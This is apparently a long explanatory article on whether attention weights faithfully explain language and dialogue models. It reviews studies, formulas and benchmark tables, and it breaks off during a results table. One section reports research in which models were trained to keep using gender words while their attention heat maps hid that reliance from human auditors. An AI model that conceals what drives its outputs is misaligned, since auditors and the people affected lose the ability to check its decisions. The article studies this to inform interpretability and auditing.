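# Whether attention weights explain what dialogue models and structured attention models do

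## What are attention weights, and when is an explanation faithful?

Most current language models use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of their input. When a chatbot produces the next word of a reply, it computes an attention weight between 0 and 1 for each earlier word in the conversation, then adds up vectors from those words in proportion to the weights. The weights are easy to extract and they sum to 1, so researchers and developers often draw them as a heat map over the text and present the darkest words as the reason for the output.

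Since 2019 researchers have argued over whether that reading is correct. The answer matters for dialogue systems, where a developer may want to know which earlier turn a reply depended on. It also matters for networks whose designers restrict attention to a graph, a tree or a few positions, partly in the hope of making the weights easier to interpret.

### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and the form of attention that nearly all large language models use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). It multiplies each vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which the network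 uses to add up the value vectors.

Take position i in the text. The network first computes a score for every position j that i may draw on, by multiplying the query of i with the key of j component by component and summing:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of components in a key. Without the division, scores tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would slow down training. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

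αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Finally the network forms the weighted sum of the value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The softmax makes attention weights relative. One position can gain weight only if others lose it, and a position may have a large weight simply because no other position scored well.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Translation systems and older dialogue models with an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output also use a second kind of attention, in which the decoder supplies the queries and the encoder supplies the keys and values. In a dialogue model, these weights link each word of the reply to the words of the conversation, which is what most people picture when they see a heat map. Current chatbots usually have no separate encoder and treat the conversation and reply as one long sequence. A mask sets the scores of all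 later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and no word can depend on the words after it.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The original model had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, with eight heads per layer. BERT-base, a 2018 transformer used in much of the research on attention, has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it computes 144 attention weights for any pair of words in its input. A single heat map shows the weights from one head or an average over many. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability only as a possible side benefit, after noticing that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences.

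### Attention on a graph

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, adapted the idea to data in the form of a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Their test cases were citation networks and interacting proteins. In a dialogue the nodes might be turns, and the edges might connect each turn to the one it answers. The score for node i drawing on node j is

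sᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a · [W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] )

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two nodes, W is a learned matrix, the sign ‖ means that the network joins the two vectors end to end, and a is a learned vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, here 0.2. A softmax follows, but its sum runs only over N(i), the neighbours of i together with i itself:

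αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ∈N(i) exp(sᵢₘ)

The new vector of node i is the weighted sum of the W hⱼ, usually after one more nonlinear function.

Graph attention differs from a transformer's self-attention in two ways. First, its scoring function adds the contributions of the two nodes, whereas a transformer multiplies query and key. The vector a has one half for each node, so the expression inside the LeakyReLU is a number that depends on i plus a number that depends on j. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) describes this as dropping the bilinear term, in which the two vectors interact, from a more general formula. (The section on whether graph attention weights are faithful covers how this affects the ranking of neighbours.) Second, a graph supplied in advance determines which positions may attend to which. It rules out every pair without an edge, for all heads alike, whereas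 a transformer's mask depends only on word order.

Veličković and colleagues also suggested, based on earlier experience in machine translation, that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

Structured attention makes each weight the probability of a part of a larger structure, such as one arc of a tree over the sentences of a text. The weight of an arc depends on which other arcs could form a complete tree with it, as well as on the scores of competing arcs at the same position.

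### A large weight on a small value

All these variants end in a weighted sum, so each input's contribution depends on both its weight and its value. Suppose a dialogue model gives two earlier turns, A and B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and that before weighting, A's value would move the output by 0.1 and B's by 3.0. A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and B contributes 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30. A heat map of the weights would show A almost black and B almost white, yet B supplies about three quarters of the total of 0.39.

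The argument goes back to Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), who proposed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* measuring the length of each weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. Their real example was BERT's separator token, a marker placed between passages in the model's input. It gets very large weights, but earlier researchers had been puzzled to find that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. They found almost no such relation for ordinary words, so the weights are most misleading for a few special tokens.

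Length is not the whole story either, because vectors have directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of a position as

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

that is, attention weight times relative length times the agreement in direction between the value vector and the output. (The value vector here is the one after the head's final learned projection.) The contributions sum to one, as the weights do, but a contribution can be negative when a value vector points against the result. No attention weight can express that. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, the weights alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first, and weights combined with direction accounted for 83 per cent. For the first token of a sequence, on which many heads pile most of their attention,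 the weights alone accounted for only 8 per cent.

Such heavily attended tokens, known as attention sinks, can still affect a model's output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Sinks with short value vectors also seem to be useful. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model predicted text steadily worse. They argue that this vector points away from those of ordinary words and so cancels the small, noisy additions that many weak weights would otherwise make.

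### What a position stands for after several layers

An attention heat map shows each weight over a word. This is reasonable in the first layer, where the vector at each position comes from the word at that position. But each layer adds to that vector a weighted sum drawn from other positions, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the result. By the fifth or tenth layer, the weights apply to vectors that mix information from several words.

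Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a film review in which the vector at the word "movie" is only 80 per cent "movie", with the rest coming from "the" and "good". If a later layer gives that vector a weight of 0.5, then on the simplest calculation 0.4 belongs to "movie" and 0.1 to its neighbours, including "good", which carries the reviewer's opinion.

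Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied how far the mixing goes in BERT by using gradients to trace each hidden vector back to the input words. The share from a position's own word fell with every layer, but it usually remained the largest single share, and most of the rest came from nearby words. So a position keeps some link to its word. The error could well be smaller for dialogue turns than for single words, because much of the mixing may stay inside a turn.

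Brunner and colleagues also proved that when an input has more tokens than a head's value vectors have components, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally yield exactly the same output for that input. A head in BERT-base, for example, uses value vectors of 64 components, so a 128-token input gives 128 weights to choose but only 64 numbers to reproduce. Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not, and called the first part "effective attention". The peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers lies in the second part, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found by another method.

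### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether attention weights explain anything depends on what an explanation has to do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often merged. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a system that forecasts rain. An explanation based on air pressure is plausible, and one based on an angry thunder god is not. But if the system did base its forecast on the thunder god, only the implausible explanation is faithful, and it is the one the system's designer needs.

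Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They conclude that people's opinion of a heat map, such as one showing attention weights, is not evidence of its faithfulness, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. They also conclude that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. A system might highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats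 usefulness to the user as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

The other rule concerns models whose designers describe them as interpretable by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim needs the same tests as any other, and they give attention as their example. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

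### How researchers test faithfulness

The simplest test compares attention weights with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, which shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's vector. Another is how much the output changes when that word alone is left out. If the weights rank the words differently from these measures, that counts against the weights, but nobody knows the right ranking. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, cites a comparison in which several well-known measures agreed only slightly with attention or with one another. The researchers who made the comparison concluded that agreement should not be used as a criterion.

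Erasure tests evaluate an explanation without comparing it to another measure of importance. The experimenter removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keeps only those inputs and checks that the output changes little (sufficiency). Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran both tests on four language models of seven to eight billion parameters, setting value vectors to zero layer by layer. Of the four measures they compared, contribution weights identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights did worst. The ranking is consistent, though the test somewhat favours contribution weights, because it deletes the vectors from which they are computed, and the main comparison leaves the attention sinks in place. Erasure also assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that the parts of an input contribute independently.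 If a customer states her budget in two turns, deleting either statement may not change the reply, even though the reply depended on the budget.

In a counterfactual attention experiment, the researcher keeps the input fixed and replaces the model's attention weights with different ones. If the output stays the same, the original weights can hardly be the only explanation for it. Jain and Wallace started the debate in 2019 with experiments of this kind, mostly on text classifiers. According to Bibal and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights inserted by hand do not belong to any trained model, and that attention may be one valid explanation among several. The dispute stems from different views of whether faithfulness requires similar explanations when one model makes similar decisions or when different models make the same predictions.

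In a direct intervention, the experimenter changes a particular weight, for instance by setting the weight on one dialogue turn to zero, and measures whether the output changes as the explanation implied. This differs from counterfactual attention, where the experimenter looks for changes to the weights that don't affect the output.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that also uses prediction. An observer guesses how a model will answer a slightly altered question, once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' errors. The models wrote these explanations in words, so the result doesn't show whether attention weights are faithful, but researchers could test an attention heat map in the same way.

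### A definition based on interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned the intuition behind these tests into a definition with two conditions. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start of training. Their definition is relative to a given model, set of interventions and tolerance. The first condition, agreement, requires the importance scores to predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance. For example, if an explanation implies that removing a turn will lower the score of the model's chosen word by 0.3, the measured drop must be close to 0.3.

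The second condition is validity, which requires that the model's training included this kind of intervention. Common ways of removing a word, such as replacing its vector with zeros or swapping in a random token, produce inputs unlike any in the training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the word mattered. Masking is a valid way to remove a word if the model was trained to fill in masked words, because its training included inputs with missing words. For interventions on a model's internal variables, Madsen and colleagues ask that the new values stay within the range observed in the model or come from values sampled for it.

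The two-turn example shows why the definition has to specify the set of interventions. Setting the value of turn A to zero lowers the output from 0.39 to 0.30, while doing the same to turn B lowers it to 0.09, so B matters more. But masking turn A before the softmax passes its weight to B and raises the output to 3.0, while masking B lowers it to 0.1. Under masking, A matters more because its large weight was keeping B's small. Both results are correct, and an explanation that predicts one of them will fail on the other.

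The definition is strict, and it comes from a company that trains its models to satisfy it. Most models in the attention debate never had their attention weights altered during training, so much of the evidence from hand-edited weights, for or against attention as an explanation, would fall short on validity. This is a reason to rely less on that evidence but not to discard it, especially where the edited weights resemble ones the model produces on its own.

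### Three claims about attention weights

Much of the confusion in this field comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the weights explain a single output, meaning that the model gave a particular reply because of the dialogue turns with large weights. The tests of faithfulness apply to this claim.

Another claim is that the weights match a linguistic structure. A head might reliably link verbs to their objects, or answers to their questions. The evidence comes from comparing the weights with linguists' annotations across many sentences or conversations. Bibal and colleagues accept such findings as an explanation of a model's general behaviour, but note that they do not explain a particular decision. For example, a head can link every answer in a negotiation to its question, yet have value vectors so short that the head does not affect the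 next offer.

The remaining claim is that changing the weights controls the output. In the two-turn example, raising B's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowering A's by the same amount lifts the output from 0.39 to 1.55. The weights control the output even though the original weights ranked the two turns' contributions in the wrong order. Madsen and colleagues make a related point about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal vectors. They say a direction found with a probe may be useful for steering the model even if the model does not normally use it. They expect explanation and control to go together in their own model, but only because its training made the same variables serve both purposes.

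## What have direct tests of attention as explanation found?

Systematic tests of whether attention weights explain single outputs began in 2019, mostly on text classifiers much simpler than a transformer. These classifiers usually use a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, which processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. Each vector also carries information from the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and a final layer predicts a label from the weighted sum. Each text therefore has only one set of weights, so researchers can plot them as a heat map without first choosing a layer or head.

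### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such classifiers on film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models for question answering and for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every word in the test texts, they computed two other importance scores, the gradient with the attention weights held fixed and the change in the output when they left the word out.

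Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the attention weights had an average tau of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out score. On posts about baseball and hockey, the agreement with the gradient was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The average did not exceed 0.47 on any dataset.

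Low agreement alone proves little, because importance measures often disagree with one another. But the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed more with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace also replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, and the agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the BiLSTM mixes words before the attention layer.

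In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, without tracing those vectors back to the original words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews, with five or ten possible labels. They erased a vector by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to one, and running the final layer again.

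Serrano and Smith's main model weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the document. Across their four datasets, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the model's label in 9 to 14 per cent of documents, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for a random sentence. The largest weight is therefore informative, but most decisions did not depend on the sentence it marked. One likely reason is that documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

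Serrano and Smith then erased items one after another until the label changed. If the weights rank items well, erasing in order of weight should change the label after few removals. This ordering usually needed fewer removals than a random one. They also ordered the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, ignoring the size of the weight. In every one of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient ordering was the one that needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ordering was. Both orderings often had to remove a large share of the items, so an explanation listing them would be very long.

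The encoder mattered here too. Labels changed much sooner when the encoder let each word draw only on its close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ordering did about as well as the gradient ordering, or better. Two separate experiments have now found that attention weights are a fair guide to importance when each vector still stands for one word, which is true only in the lowest layers of a transformer.

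### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace's other experiment was about counterfactual attention. First they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the typical change in the output. Often it was very small, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged:

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ 0.01

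JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the new weights α′ are from the original weights α. It ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, so with two labels, each label's probability can change by at most one percentage point in the search.

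In one example, a viewer calls a film a waste of time, and the classifier scores the review 0.01, which is clearly negative. The original attention weights favour the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that favour "was" and give the same score. For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible without much change in the prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in such a summary are almost enough to show that the patient has diabetes.

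Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the counterfactual weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that no trained model had produced those weights, since Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text. It is also unsurprising that such weights exist, because an average IMDb review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so many different weightings of the tokens can produce the same number.

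To make the test fairer, they trained whole models as adversaries. Each adversary had to copy the predictions of an ordinary model while using different weights, and training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the ordinary model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and λ sets how much the training rewards that distance.

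Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary on each of the four datasets they kept for this test. Its weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, and its F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) was as good as the original's. They stress that Jain and Wallace's search had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can vary. But on the film reviews, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, not far from the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902 for the ordinary model. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. The objection that no real model would have such weights therefore holds for some tasks but not others.

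Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly varied on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied a great deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. But if two models trained in the same way give similar predictions and highlight different words, a user who sees only one model's heat map could easily mistake an accident of training for the reason behind the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter list this kind of variation in their talk slides as a sign that attention might be bad for explanation.

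### Weights reused in a simpler model

The most positive evidence in the reply comes from testing whether attention weights are useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the weights from the BiLSTM classifiers and trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using those weights. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simple network. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

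| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the BiLSTM's weights worked better than both equal weights and the weights the simple network learned itself. The adversary's weights were usually much worse, even though its predictions closely matched the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives the attention layer real information about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily fake this information.

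That result refutes the idea that attention weights are arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful. The test shows that the highlighted words help to predict the label, but a model can highlight useful words without having relied on them in a particular case. The adversary's poor score is also ambiguous. Its encoder may have moved the useful information to other positions, and its weights may correctly pick out those positions. The simple network has no encoder, so it would not find that information there.

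In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the existence of adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention. They think attention can still serve as a plausible explanation, and in some tasks as partial evidence of what a model uses.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Neither side had shown that a model's own weights could conceal something that an auditor was looking for. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did. They chose a set of "impermissible" words in each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms", and added a penalty to the training objective:

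R = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the attention mass on the impermissible words. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches one. The objective still allows the model to use these words, provided that it gives them little attention weight.

One task was to say whether a short biography describes a man or a woman, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. An ordinary BERT put 81 per cent of its attention mass on the pronouns and was always right. After training with a penalty on that attention, the mass fell below 0.001 per cent and accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. A BERT trained on biographies without pronouns reached only 72.8 per cent accuracy, so the penalised model must have been using them. Another task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in data where gender was a strong clue. With the penalty, a BiLSTM's attention mass on gender words fell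 from 50 to 0.08 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

The method did not always work. When Pruthi and colleagues attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and made all the words of the review impermissible, BERT's attention weights completely hid its reliance on the review, but the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 77 to about 61 per cent. They suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to classify the reviews accurately while hiding their reliance on them.

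The researchers also found how some of the models used pronouns while giving them almost no attention. The BiLSTM passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero in the trained model, it still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder could not pass information between words, and the same change reduced it to guessing. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight was enough.

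Pruthi and colleagues then showed heat maps from the surgeon task to three graduate students, who judged 50 examples from each of three models. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, although that model also relied on gender. They rated the manipulated maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. Three people is a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect when the maps highlight nothing suspicious.

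Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that attention weights in ordinary models conceal which words the models use. It matters for audits because a low weight on a word cannot establish that a model ignores it, especially when the developer has a reason to want that conclusion.

### Whether the task needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that some of the classifiers in the early experiments hardly needed attention. When they trained versions of the models that gave all words equal weight, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on world and business news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the posts about baseball and hockey. The loss was largest for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. Altering weights that contribute little to performance is a poor test of attention in general, and they dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments.

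Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared classifiers of single texts with models that read two texts. With equal attention weights in both training and use, their main classifier lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on any of four datasets. The two-text models, which handled natural language inference and question answering, lost between 27 and 48 points.

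Vashishth and colleagues explain this by what the weights depend on. In a model that classifies single texts, each word's score depends on its own vector and a learned vector that is the same for every text. They compare this to a gate that controls how much of each word gets through. When there are two texts, the score of a word in one also depends on the other, so a word can matter for one question but not another. They argue that only weights that depend on both texts should be called attention and can reflect a model's reasoning.

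Part of the contrast comes from the models' design. In the basic model for two texts, the final layer receives a weighted sum of vectors from the first text only. The second text can affect the answer only by changing the weights, so it has no effect when the weights are all equal. On the Stanford inference data, equal weights reduced accuracy from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three equally common labels would achieve. This shows that the weights as a whole carry necessary information, but not that the word with the largest weight was the reason for the answer.

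Jain and Wallace's figures suggest that a model can need attention even when its weights agree poorly with other measures of importance. For their question-answering models, which also needed attention, the average tau between weights and gradients was only 0.17 to 0.30, lower than for most of their classifiers. The weights in such tasks do seem harder to replace. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training adversaries works for classification but failed to produce different weights for question answering and natural language inference. This rules out one objection to attention as an explanation, but it does not explain why the weights agree poorly with other measures.

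A model can also depend on its attention weights even when the task does not require them. Vashishth and colleagues' classifier of Yelp reviews lost only half a point when they trained it with equal weights from the start, but 7.8 points when they trained it normally and then shuffled its weights. The loss on news topics was less than one point in both cases. Systems that generate a reply or a translation more closely resemble the models that take two texts, because their weights depend on what they have written so far as well as on the input.

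### Why a large weight can mean little

The manipulated classifier, with its very long vectors for pronouns, is an extreme case of what Kobayashi and colleagues observed in ordinary BERT, where the length of the value vector can cancel or outweigh the attention weight. Pruthi and colleagues' result adds that a developer can lower the attention weight and let training increase the vector length to compensate, because the two are to some extent interchangeable.

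Attention sinks make heat maps hard to interpret. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.95 and one ordinary word gets 0.03. A map that includes the first token shows one dark mark that carries almost no information about the content. Leaving that token out and rescaling the rest raises the word's weight to 0.6, which makes the word look decisive even though its original weight was only 0.03.

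A weight also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a turn raises or lowers a score. A system deciding whether to offer a customer a refund might put a weight of 0.7 on a turn whose value lowers the refund score by 0.5, and a weight of 0.3 on a turn whose value raises it by 3.0. The contributions are −0.35 and +0.90, so the total is 0.55 and the system offers the refund. A heat map of the weights would make the first turn look like the main reason for the offer, even though that turn made the offer less likely. The faithfulness violation test, introduced in 2022, looks for inputs with a high weight and a negative effect on the predicted class.

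### Attribution methods as an alternative

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) asks why anyone should use attention as explanation "when we have saliency methods". Saliency methods, also called attribution methods, score each input word by its effect on the output. They include gradients and methods that leave words out.

The argument for using gradients or leave-one-out tests instead of attention is that they measure how much a prediction depends on each input word. An attention weight describes one step of the calculation, after an encoder may have mixed information from different words and before later layers transform the weighted sum. A gradient with respect to the input follows the whole path from the word to the output, and leaving the word out tests that path directly. Both measures can also be positive or negative. Attention would need some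 other advantage to be the better choice for finding which words a prediction depended on.

Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments support this for 2019 models, where gradients usually found smaller sets of decisive items than attention did. But a gradient may be a poor guide to what happens when a word is absent, and leaving words out produces odd texts. Jain and Wallace warned against treating either measure as the ground truth. The newest faithfulness tests do not consistently show the advantage that attribution methods have in principle.

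### Tests on newer language models

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared attention and gradients in seven open language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models are small by current standards, but they are transformers that generate text, unlike the classifiers of 2019. The tasks were sentiment analysis of short and long film reviews, natural language inference and news topic classification.

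The procedure keeps the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the others, and measures how much of the model's original score survives:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with the full text − score with empty input)

One test measures how much of a model's score remains when the model is given only the tokens an explanation selects, then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so an uninformative explanation should get about 50 per cent. In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. It gives 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with an empty text. The two words therefore retain 0.22 of the 0.28 that the full text adds to the empty-text score,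 or 79 per cent. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent.

The random baseline corrects a weakness of earlier erasure tests. Deleting most of a text nearly always changes a model's output, so a raw score can't show whether the choice of words mattered. Basu and Chakraborty kept only the tokens an explanation selected and deleted the rest of the text. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, those tokens did worse than random ones.

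Only four of those 18 cases involved attention, with win rates of 44 to 49 per cent, not far below chance. The other 14 involved gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest and had win rates as low as 29.5 per cent. Attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 direct comparisons. This is nearly the reverse of what Serrano and Smith found, although they used a different gradient, taken with respect to the attention weights, and erased items inside the network. A simple gradient is not automatically more faithful than attention, though these results do not overturn the general case for attribution methods. In a smaller test on BERT, Basu and Chakraborty added two more elaborate attribution methods, and no method performed best on all five datasets.

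Attention's results were also uneven. Its win rate for long film reviews was 94.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 and 44.0 per cent in GPT-2. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful when its win rate exceeds 60 per cent, and attention passed that threshold in 16 of 28 cases. The threshold is low, since at 60 per cent random words still do at least as well four times in ten.

The result can depend on how the experimenter removes words. Basu and Chakraborty tried both deleting the unimportant tokens and replacing them with tokens from other examples, which keeps the text at its original length. For Llama 3.2 on natural language inference, attention's win rate was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was about 77 per cent with both methods. In five of the 28 combinations, switching the method moved attention's win rate across their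 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as real uncertainty.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. With GPT-2 on short reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent across five prompts. The preprint's broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure, partly because it gives GPT-2's attention in French a win rate of 15.8 per cent in one table and 49.0 per cent in another, with the same share of tokens kept.

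Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all layers and heads, including heads that put most of their weight on the first token. Choosing heads more carefully might give better results, and so might correcting for the value vectors. The value-vector correction is consistent with the erasure tests of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, in which raw attention weights did worst. In small modern language models, averaged attention weights usually contain some information about which words matter, but they leave out information that is available in the same layer.

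Finally, Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that match human judgement are also more faithful. The inference dataset includes the words that people marked as justifying each answer. In GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the overlap between those words and the model's top-ranked tokens had almost no correlation with the win rate (coefficients between −0.04 and 0.04). With about 400 examples per model, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so a weak relation remains possible. The result still supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by human opinion.

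## Do attention weights show which earlier turns a reply depended on?

The classifiers in the early tests had one set of attention weights per text and a few possible labels. A model that writes replies computes a new set of weights for every word it produces, in every head of every layer. A decoder like the original transformer's, with six layers of eight heads, computes 960 sets of weights over the conversation for a 20-word reply.

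The output is also harder to explain than a label. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* that most messages have many acceptable replies, and that the words of a good reply may not match particular words in the message. "Good. Thank you for asking" is a natural answer to "How are you today?", but they share only the word "you". Each word of a reply also depends on the reply's earlier words. After "thank", the word "you" is likely whatever the conversation was about, so the attention weights for "you" may show little about the earlier turns.

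### Comparing attention with human judgement

In *ReCoSa*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2019) built a dialogue model with attention weights intended to pick out the few turns that matter for a reply. A recurrent network encodes each earlier turn as a single vector, and self-attention lets the turns exchange information. Then, for each word of the reply, each of six attention heads gives every earlier turn one weight.

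To check whether they did, Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 conversations with their replies from a Chinese customer-service dataset. Three doctoral students in computer science marked each earlier turn as related or unrelated to the reply. The students agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.514 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ranked the turns by attention weight and calculated what percentage of the top-ranked turns the students had marked as related. They left out the turn just before the reply, which the students had marked as related in 80 per cent of cases.

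The two baselines were WSeq, which weights each turn by its similarity to the last one, and HRAN, a recurrent model with an older form of attention.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSeq | 35.2 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 17.5 |
| HRAN | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| ReCoSa, lowest head | 17.3 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
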